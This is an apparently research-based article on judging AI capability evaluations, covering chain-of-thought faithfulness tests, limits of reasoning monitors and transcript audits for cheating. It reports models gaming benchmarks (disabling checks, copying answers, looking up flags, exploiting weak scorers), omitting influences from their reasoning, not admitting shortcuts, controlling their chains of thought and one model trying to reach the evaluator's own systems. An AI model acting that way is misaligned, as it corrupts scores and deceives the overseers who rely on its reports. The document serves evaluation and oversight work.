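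Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They biased the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by including an answer from a supposed expert, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this finding rules out the simple picture in which the question shapes the chain of thought and only the chain of thought shapes the answer.

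In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

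Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had previously given a certain answer, an answer in data attached to the question, and an answer from a leaked source. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

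Young also counted keywords separately in the thinking text, which the models write first, and in the answer text that a user sees. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the 10,506 runs in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of these runs, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never used a keyword in its answers in 819 such runs, although its thinking text contained one in 93.0% of them.

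Keyword counts are a crude measure of acknowledgment. One of the keywords for the hint about an earlier answer is "consistent", and a model could easily write that a result is consistent with option (c) without thinking of the hint. The thinking text is usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain such a word. The 87.5% is probably too high, and counting the same words in runs without hints would show by how much. But the difference between the thinking text and the answer seems to be real for at least the leaked-answer hint. Its keywords include "stolen" and "unauthorized", which rarely come up by accident in a science question, and 62.7% of the cases with that hint had keywords only in the thinking text.

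Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. Either way, an evaluator who reads only the user-facing explanation can miss a cue that the thinking text covers at length. Outside evaluators may not always get even a summary of that text. According to OpenAI, when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the user-facing interface did not consistently provide reasoning summaries, and up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

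The hints in these studies point to wrong answers, but an evaluator interpreting a pass needs to know about cues that point to the right one. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, acknowledgment rates measured with misleading hints greatly overstate how often models acknowledge the cues behind unsound passes.

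### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The results also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 changed answers. The first searched for 38 word patterns and found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases. The second ran the same search and then had a panel of three language models vote on the cases without a match, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third used only Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer, and found acknowledgments in 69.7% of cases.

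The panel method and the single judge differed much more on some hints than on others:

| Hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Claimed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Leaked answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the panel method accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the panel method rejected. Kappa was 0.06, so the two agreed hardly more often than by chance. A model's reasoning might mention that the professor favours (c) and then argue for (c) on scientific grounds, without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason.

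The models' rankings also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 for faithfulness with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel method and 74.8% with Sonnet, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. The studies used different prompts and versions of the model, so the choice of classifier explains only part of that range.

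A hazard evaluator could use such a rate to estimate how many passes relied on a cue. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 passes 200 questions and mentions a cue in 14 of those passes. If it mentions 94.8% of the cues it uses, it used a cue in about 15 passes (14/0.948), but if it mentions 39% of them, it used one in about 36. The evaluator should use the same classifier to count the 14 mentions and to measure the rate, because a strict classifier lowers both numbers and some of the error cancels when one is divided by the other. The estimate will still be too low if the model mentions cues less often when they lead to the right answer.

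The rest of a model's stated reasoning can be true even if it doesn't mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete text as unfaithful. A model performs many computations in parallel, and a few paragraphs can't describe them all. On questions that require several facts, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could generate more text.

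This is a fair objection to calling such a model deceptive, but it doesn't help an evaluator much. If a full stop after option (b) influenced the answer and the chain leaves that out, she doesn't learn what she needs to know, even if everything in the chain is true. A chain that mentions a hint may still leave out another influence, so the mention proves little about the rest of the chain.

### Cutting the chain and inserting errors

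In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task.

If a model gives the same answer with half its chain missing, it did not need the missing half to reach that answer. The full chain may still be accurate, though, because the model could have worked out the answer internally before writing and then described that work correctly. The result also depends on the model's capability. Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended more on its chain than others in the same family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion, possibly because smaller models cannot make good use of a chain and larger ones do not need it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the experiment on other models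 and, for similar reasons, questions whether the measure captures faithfulness at all.

The position of an error in the chain may matter as well. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young cites work by Ye and colleagues, who found that text after the first 70% to 85% of a chain has less and less influence on the answer. Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal activity and found that the answer is often fixed early, though the model continues to write. On this evidence, an error near the end of a chain is a weaker reason to discount a pass than the same error near the beginning.

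Inserting an error gives clearer results when the answer does change. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct answers with at least three steps of reasoning, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They changed numbers or operations in school mathematics problems. In other subjects, they used statements that, for example, confidently asserted a wrong answer or denied a true premise. The model could then ignore the error and continue correctly, point out the error and recover, or follow it to a wrong answer.

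Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight Google model:

| Benchmark | Usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

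An LLM judge sorted the continuations, and its prompt strongly affected whether it classed a recovery as ignoring the error or correcting it. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of recoveries classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The last column did not depend on the prompt, and two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error.

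Models followed errors more often on harder tasks, even when the errors were of the same kind. Gemma followed altered numbers 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K. A Llama model showed the same trend. A DeepSeek model with extra training in reasoning followed far fewer errors overall, and the difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

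Jia and Mu's experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so that a monitor learns nothing from reading it. After the altered step the model keeps writing, and the new text may contain the calculation that produces the answer. A model that finds the error and corrects it has used the text, even though its answer stays the same. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect, though an answer that follows the error is good evidence that it does. Jia and Mu also point out that they measure how tightly the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model.

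For the PCR pass, the most useful version of this test would remove an error instead of adding one. The evaluator could keep the model's reasoning up to the claim that the control has no primers, replace that claim with a true statement about what the tube contains, and let the model continue. She would do this several times, because answers vary from run to run, and compare the results with continuations from the original text. If the model still picks (b), its answer did not depend on the false claim. If it now often picks another option, the claim helped produce the pass.

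### Answers with no written reasoning

The most extreme way to cut a chain of thought is to allow none, so that the model must find the answer in a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through its layers. The UK AI Security Institute measured how well models do this on mathematics competition problems. It used a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. OpenAI reports the institute's estimate as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its estimate for Astra too high.

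Even a much lower figure would matter for interpreting rationales, because a biologist could probably answer the PCR question in a minute or two. A horizon measured on mathematics problems does not translate directly to biology, but a model that can solve a fairly long competition problem without writing anything may well be able to pick (b) before it starts to explain. Its explanation could then be wrong or missing without affecting the answer.

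In an extreme example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. An expert would find nothing relevant in that text, although the model evidently had the information needed to answer.

Reasoning can also be too compressed to grade. One of OpenAI's other examples is a physics problem about how fast particles must travel for more of them to reach a detector before decaying. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning began with remarks about an instruction to alternate capital and small letters, and the only physics in it was a line of arithmetic with the letter of the answer. The arithmetic relies on an unstated close approximation, which a strict grader might count as an unexplained step, although a physicist could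 fill in the rest. The UK institute found that Astra compresses its reasoning more than Sol does and uses unclear phrases more often.

A flawed or missing rationale is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. If an evaluator removed every pass with an unsound rationale from a virology score, the score could be too low to reflect what the model can do, and a developer might relax safeguards as a result. An unsound rationale still matters to a novice who depends on it.

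### Whether unfaithful reasoning is still informative

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this evidence. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that chains of thought make a model interpretable. It estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

The best-developed reply is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative. A model can use a simple hint without writing it down, but it needs the scratchpad for reasoning too long for a single forward pass, and that reasoning has to appear there in some form. Many of the behaviours developers fear most, such as planning sabotage, seem complex enough to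 require the scratchpad.

To test the argument, METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were integers instead of multiple-choice options, so guessing was impractical. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to a brainteaser buried in an email exchange. For each clue, METR estimated the probability that a model would assign to the clued answer without writing out a chain of thought. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if this probability was 1% or less.

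METR judged the chains by strict faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and by relaxed faithfulness, which requires only that it show every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2 and the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain fails the strict standard because it gives a false account of where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

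The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but by the relaxed standard METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning. A separate language model, which saw the problem and the solution but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. It detected about 99% of the runs that used a clue even when the clue was simple enough to need no reasoning.

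These error rates would still be a problem for an evaluator if few passes used a cue. If 5% of a model's passes used one, the detector would flag nearly all of them, but also 3.8% of the genuine passes. About 42% of the flagged passes would then be genuine, which is too many to remove from a score without checking them.

METR also used an unnatural prompt designed to make its models use the clues, and it acknowledges that this may have made them more open about doing so. The detector also had an advantage because the problems were too hard for the models. A chain of thought that reaches the right integer without a derivation looks suspicious, whereas a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option in a multiple-choice question.

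The 2026 results support this last concern. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol read Astra's chains of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done or what had influenced it. On health queries that tested whether a patient's opinion would influence Astra, the opinion shifted its answers, but its chains gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Sol had difficulty detecting this influence, even in longer chains. So a chain can fail to reveal a simple influence when the model can give other plausible reasons, as it could on most multiple-choice hazard questions.

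Across all the tests, Sol could infer less from Astra's chains than from its own at most lengths, though the difference narrowed as chains grew longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains that omit evidence, including more that are empty or nearly so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, but this decline appeared in tests that, like most hazard evaluations, included no such instruction.

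On the patient-opinion queries and one science test, Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than Sol's did. Young's keyword counts would suggest the opposite, which is a reason not to assume that the answer text always discloses less than the stated reasoning.

METR's claim about tasks that require written reasoning has held up better. Emmons and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that models have more difficulty leaving reasoning out when the task needs it. Jia and Mu also found that answers depended more on the chain as tasks became harder, although they studied small models and forced the errors on them. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems in secret while it worked on software. The problems required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, and a monitor that could read the full record always noticed the secret work. The claim is not settled, as the title of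 *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI tested this with harmless instructions, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to keep a cue out of its reasoning, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

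The bigger problem for METR's argument is that fewer tasks may require written reasoning. If the UK institute's estimates are roughly right, Astra can now solve problems without written reasoning that Sol could solve only with it. Changes in model design could speed up this trend. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each token. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and go further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on keeping chains of thought readable.

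An evaluator can check how much this matters for her test by rerunning it with written reasoning switched off. On questions that the model passes both ways, it doesn't need the written reasoning, so a flaw there is weak evidence about how it reached the answer. When the model passes a question only with written reasoning, that reasoning probably helped produce the answer and deserves a closer reading. Short multiple-choice questions are likely to fall mostly into the first group and long agent tasks into the second.

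### What a pass supports

Soundness and faithfulness are separate properties, so the stated reasoning that accompanies a passing answer can have both, either one or neither. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) makes the same distinction in its grading instructions, under which a chain of thought with a wrong calculation can still be faithful.

| | Reasoning faithful | Reasoning unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning sound** | The model reached the answer by correct reasoning. It can probably answer similar questions, and its explanation would help a novice. | The model can write a correct explanation, which would help a novice. Something else produced the answer, so the pass is weak evidence about similar questions. |
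| **Reasoning unsound** | A false step led to the right answer. The pass is not evidence of the capability, and the model should fail when the same false step points to a wrong option. | The explanation would mislead a novice, but it does not show how the model reached the answer. The capability may be present or absent. |

Even when a model's stated reasoning is sound and faithful, the model may have memorized the whole argument, in which case it could fail on a problem that no textbook covers.

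When reasoning is sound but unfaithful, the evaluator can't tell whether the model used a shortcut or reasoned correctly in some way that the text doesn't record. To find out, she needs the changed versions of the question, such as the one where every lane of the gel is blank. These versions are just as useful when the reasoning is both unsound and unfaithful, because a model that answers all of them correctly has shown that it can use the evidence, even if its explanations are bad.

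An expert can judge whether the stated reasoning is sound, so the evaluator usually knows which row of the table a pass belongs to. She rarely knows the column, which depends on whether that reasoning produced the answer. Hint tests give only a model's rate over many questions, and that rate varies with the hint and the classifier. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* that knowing the answer is correct doesn't help either.

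Liu and colleagues split a chain of reasoning into steps and identified the earlier steps that each one logically requires. They then measured how much the model's predictions of each step and of the answer depended on what came before. The unfaithful share is the fraction of this dependence that comes from anything other than the logically required steps. On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, this share had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. It was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, so an evaluator with limited time might begin with the passes on which repeated attempts disagree.

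For a single important pass, she can edit the chain and let the model continue, as in the PCR example. If the model picks another option without the claim about primers, the pass belongs in the lower left cell and she can discard it. If it keeps choosing (b), she has no grounds to discard the pass, but she still doesn't know whether the model understood the gel.

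## Reading agent transcripts for forbidden shortcuts

An agent's transcript can settle some of these cases, because it records what the model did as well as what it wrote. Suppose the transcript shows that the model that picked (b) searched the web for the exact wording of the PCR question and opened a page with the answer just before it replied. The evaluator would then have good reason to reject the pass as evidence of troubleshooting, whatever the model wrote about primers.

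The model writes its own chain of thought, but the evaluation software records the tool calls and their results. This record is most useful in capture-the-flag tasks, where an agent has to find a secret string (the flag) by breaking into a simulated system. A reviewer can trace an accepted flag to where it first appears. If that is in the target's output after a working attack, the pass is probably sound. If it is on a web page, the agent looked the flag up, and if it is in the model's own text, the model remembered or guessed it. In an early study of 6,390 cyber transcripts, AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, ran a quick check for signs of lucky guesses or a broken scorer by looking for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model. It found none.

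An agent's actions can reveal a shortcut even when its answer is correct. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes a run on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It ran none of them and copied the labels from the code that draws the plot. An expert would find no error in the answer, even though the model had not reproduced any results.

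Remembered answers usually leave no such trace. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 passed one task with a secret key that appeared in neither the prompt nor any tool output. It had apparently learned the key from public information during training. Two LLM judges and a human reviewer noticed this, but none was sure that it counted as a violation.

### Whose rules count

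AISI defines cheating as a model taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines cheating more broadly. In the *Background* to its study of cheating, CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if no rule forbade it and the model had no way of knowing. This definition suits someone who wants to know what a score measures, because a pass by an unintended route is equally uninformative whether or not the prompt prohibited that route. AISI's definition is better for judging the model's conduct. Cheating rates based on different definitions are hard to compare.

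### The CAISI review

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of CAISI's search for cheating in its own past agent runs. Language models read the transcripts and flagged suspicious ones, and people then checked each reported case of successful cheating.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for flags or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
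| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench's challenges come from past hacking competitions, and many have solutions posted online. CAISI's agents had internet access and tools for running code. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

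Since four cases make up 0.3%, the review must have covered more than a thousand Cybench runs. Many of those runs failed or came from older models, so 0.3% is a poor estimate of the share of GPT-5's passes that were unsound, which was almost certainly higher.

On CVE-Bench, an agent proves that its attack works by causing some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that sends the server into an endless loop. It overloaded the server with data instead, and passed because the scorer checked only whether the server had stopped. At least five models passed tasks in similar ways, and several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, so the tasks were largely at fault.

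Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

### How reviewers scan and confirm

A review starts with the rules, and CAISI found that its own were poor. It had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about the flaw, yet it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable because human researchers often do so. Under the new wording in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, models may inspect the source code but may not look up attack code or analyses of the flaw, and they fail if they cause the required effect without using the flaw. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the judges.

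CAISI deliberately started with judges that were too strict and might flag every web search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged passages and narrowed the criteria. The judges did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and told them whether the run had passed, which they had trouble determining themselves. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several judges, because disagreements revealed unclear rules and combining verdicts reduced the effect of one judge's occasional mistakes.

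Looking for a forbidden action is usually easier than checking a proof, which judges did so badly at in the error-injection tests. But the action may be a single command in a very long transcript. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluation runs use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, far too many for anyone to read. Tools such as *Transect* (2026) summarize the agent's activities and link the summary to the passages it is based on.

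In 2026, CAISI followed up its review with *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, which introduces *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building a judge. Good candidates are runs that passed in suspiciously few steps and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, so the paper advises requiring them to cite the relevant lines. Ideally, the people who check a judge should not see its verdicts first.

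### Estimating what the judges miss

Checking only the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but cannot reveal missed cases. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to read a sample of the unflagged transcripts too.

Mohl and colleagues measured both kinds of error. One of their judges checked for runs in which the agent had access to information that gave away the answer. In this role, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that human reviewers identified and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 42% but cleared 95%.

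Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain such a case, and an evaluator uses the GPT-5.4 judge. The judge will flag about 70 of them, along with 144 harmless transcripts, so two thirds of its flags will be wrong. The other 30 will be among the 786 unflagged transcripts. If the evaluator reads 50 of these at random, she should find about two cases. Each transcript in her sample represents almost 16 unflagged ones, so she would estimate about 31 missed cases and about 101 in total. But a sample of 50 could easily contain no cases or four, which would change her estimated total to 70 or about 133.

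If a review finds no violations, the evaluator can still calculate how much cheating she might have missed. When 5% of transcripts contain a violation and the reviewer catches a share s of them, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is (1 − 0.05s)^n. This chance falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts for a person who catches 80% of violations, and at about 120 for a judge that catches half. These match the minimum sample sizes that Mohl and colleagues recommend for ruling out a violation rate of 5% or more. Ruling out much rarer cheating, such as the 0.3% that CAISI found on Cybench, would take far larger samples.

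The measured error rates may be too low. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the judges' output while grading the test transcripts, so they may have missed some of the same cases the judges missed. Results also varied between benchmarks. The judges wrongly flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because seeking protected information is part of those tasks.

### Repairing the task and running it again

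Once reviewers confirm a shortcut, the evaluator can block it by correcting the scorer, removing files that give away the answer or restricting internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites, because agents sometimes used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation. Overly strict rules would make the score a poor guide to what a model can do in practice.

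A new run matters because a model that cheated on a task may also be able to solve it properly. The best evidence comes from *Every Model Cheats*, in which Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models with web search 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. The baseline contained no rule against cheating, the standard version forbade looking up the solution or reading the flag from the task's files, and the severe version threatened automatic failure.

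| Instructions | Passes | Clean passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Average share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 132 | 78 | 33.0% |
| Standard (21 models) | 204 | 174 | 30 | 18.6% |
| Severe | 185 | 174 | 11 | 8.5% |

An LLM judge read every transcript, and a program searched for typical signs of cheating, such as a competition's name in a web search. The judge then reconsidered cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person resolved the rest. The program was necessary because the judge missed more cheating in transcripts with over 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111.

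At baseline, 37.1% of passes showed signs of cheating. GPT-5.4 had ten passes, of which only two were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues divide all passes by clean passes and conclude that its score was inflated fivefold. But with a simple rule against cheating, the same model had nine clean passes. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes and eleven with signs of cheating at baseline, and twenty clean passes with the rule. Both models had apparently taken shortcuts on many challenges that they could solve without them.

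Across all models, rejecting the 78 doubtful baseline passes would leave 132, about a quarter fewer than the 174 clean passes under either set of rules. The comparison is rough because each model tried each challenge only once under each set of instructions. Some clean passes may also rest on remembered solutions. Even so, the clean baseline passes seem to understate what the models could do, and the total under the standard rule is probably a closer estimate.

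The 37.1% is much higher than CAISI's 0.3% for the same benchmark, partly because CAISI divided by all runs and Kouremetis and colleagues divided by passes. But even as a share of all baseline runs, the 78 cases Kouremetis and colleagues found come to about 15%. They also counted a pass as cheated if the agent tried a shortcut at any point, even if it then solved the challenge properly, whereas CAISI counted only solutions that came from cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already discourage cheating, but CAISI's Cybench instructions had no rule against looking up solutions, so newer models and a dedicated search tool are more likely reasons.

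Rules in a prompt do not replace fixing the task. Eight models still had passes with signs of cheating under the severe instructions, and the cheating attempts shifted from web searches towards looking for the flag in the test environment.

### The AISI study

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI gave the models capture-the-flag tasks with a defined scope and did not prompt any of them to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* give the same rates of attempted cheating, taken from AISI's charts and based on 475 runs per model.

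| Model | Runs with a detected attempt | Full reasoning available to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | Yes |

With 475 runs, sampling error alone is about two to three percentage points in either direction, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

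The rates count attempts, including failed ones, so they do not show how many passes were unsound. Agents commonly searched for solutions online, attacked systems other than the target or probed the evaluation software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) adds that some guessed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

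An LLM judge, which AISI calls a monitor, labelled both whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It may miss more than the test suggests, because the test could not include kinds of cheating that nobody had noticed. But any remaining false alarms would inflate the rates, so they are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely flags honest runs.

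One model went well beyond the usual shortcuts when AISI accidentally gave it an unsolvable task. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Reviewing a transcript after a run can't prevent harm during the run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a later incident in which agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen.

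### Asking the model

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the task allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

When interpreting a score, an evaluator needs to know whether the model took a shortcut more than whether the model thinks the shortcut was wrong. If a model reports that it looked up a published solution and considered this permissible, the evaluator can confirm the lookup in the transcript. Asking models about their conduct is therefore somewhat more useful than the low share that called it wrong suggests. However, a denial is weak evidence that a model took no shortcut, because models often failed to mention what they had done.

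The chain of thought was also unreliable. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it lacked access to their full reasoning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the forbidden action in 87% of cases, because the model sets how much it writes before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other runs, the reasoning discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step anyway.

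These omissions are consistent with the hint tests, in which models often didn't mention what had influenced them. Here, though, the evaluator can still see the action, so a record of actions is more dependable than stated reasoning for finding forbidden shortcuts. Reviewing the record still isn't easy, and AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An audit of 15 benchmarks

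In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem across 15 agent benchmarks and 2,385 runs. Their tool first selects suspicious passages from each run's records. An LLM judge must then establish that the task exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the scorer rewarded the result. The judge must cite a specific event or file for each finding. A run in which the agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it does not count.

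The judge found misleading scores in 67.0% of 494 runs on Frontier Science, a test of research tasks, and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, which covers research and engineering. The share was 21.7% or lower in every other group of runs, and zero in five of them. On Frontier Science, the agents had mostly found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

These percentages do not measure how common cheating is on agent benchmarks in general. Shao and colleagues had picked out suspicious runs in advance for five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs, and the 331 misleading passes are about a third of all 960 attempts. Most passes on this benchmark are still poor evidence of independent research ability.

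The researchers also compared the judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. The judge found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. It missed about a quarter of the copying, so the true share may be higher than 67%. The judge flagged none of the 820 runs in the five groups with no findings, so false alarms must be much rarer there. If it wrongly flagged honest runs as often everywhere as it did on Frontier Science, many flags on benchmarks with little cheating would be false.

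Some misleading scores involve no cheating. The scorer for one benchmark, WildClawBench, gave full marks to an empty submission, and a reviewer who looked only for forbidden actions would have missed the error.

Other shortcuts look like ordinary work. In a test case that Shao and colleagues constructed, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The dataset listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. A reviewer could not tell from the code alone that the method had avoided the real problem, and would have to know how the data were made.

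### Whether cheating shows a capability

Getting around a scorer can take skill, and in a hazard evaluation that skill may matter more than the one the task was meant to test. The Decoder mentions an attack in which OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solution to a benchmark. An evaluator who just marked such a run as a failure would lose evidence about what the models can do to a real target. The same applies to the model that tried to reach AISI's systems.

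A shortcut is evidence only of the skill it required. A model that overloads a server has shown that it can disable a weakly protected machine, which takes little expertise, but not that it can turn a software flaw into an attack. If a model hacked a test server to get the answers to virology questions, the evaluator would learn something about its cyber skills but not about its knowledge of virology.

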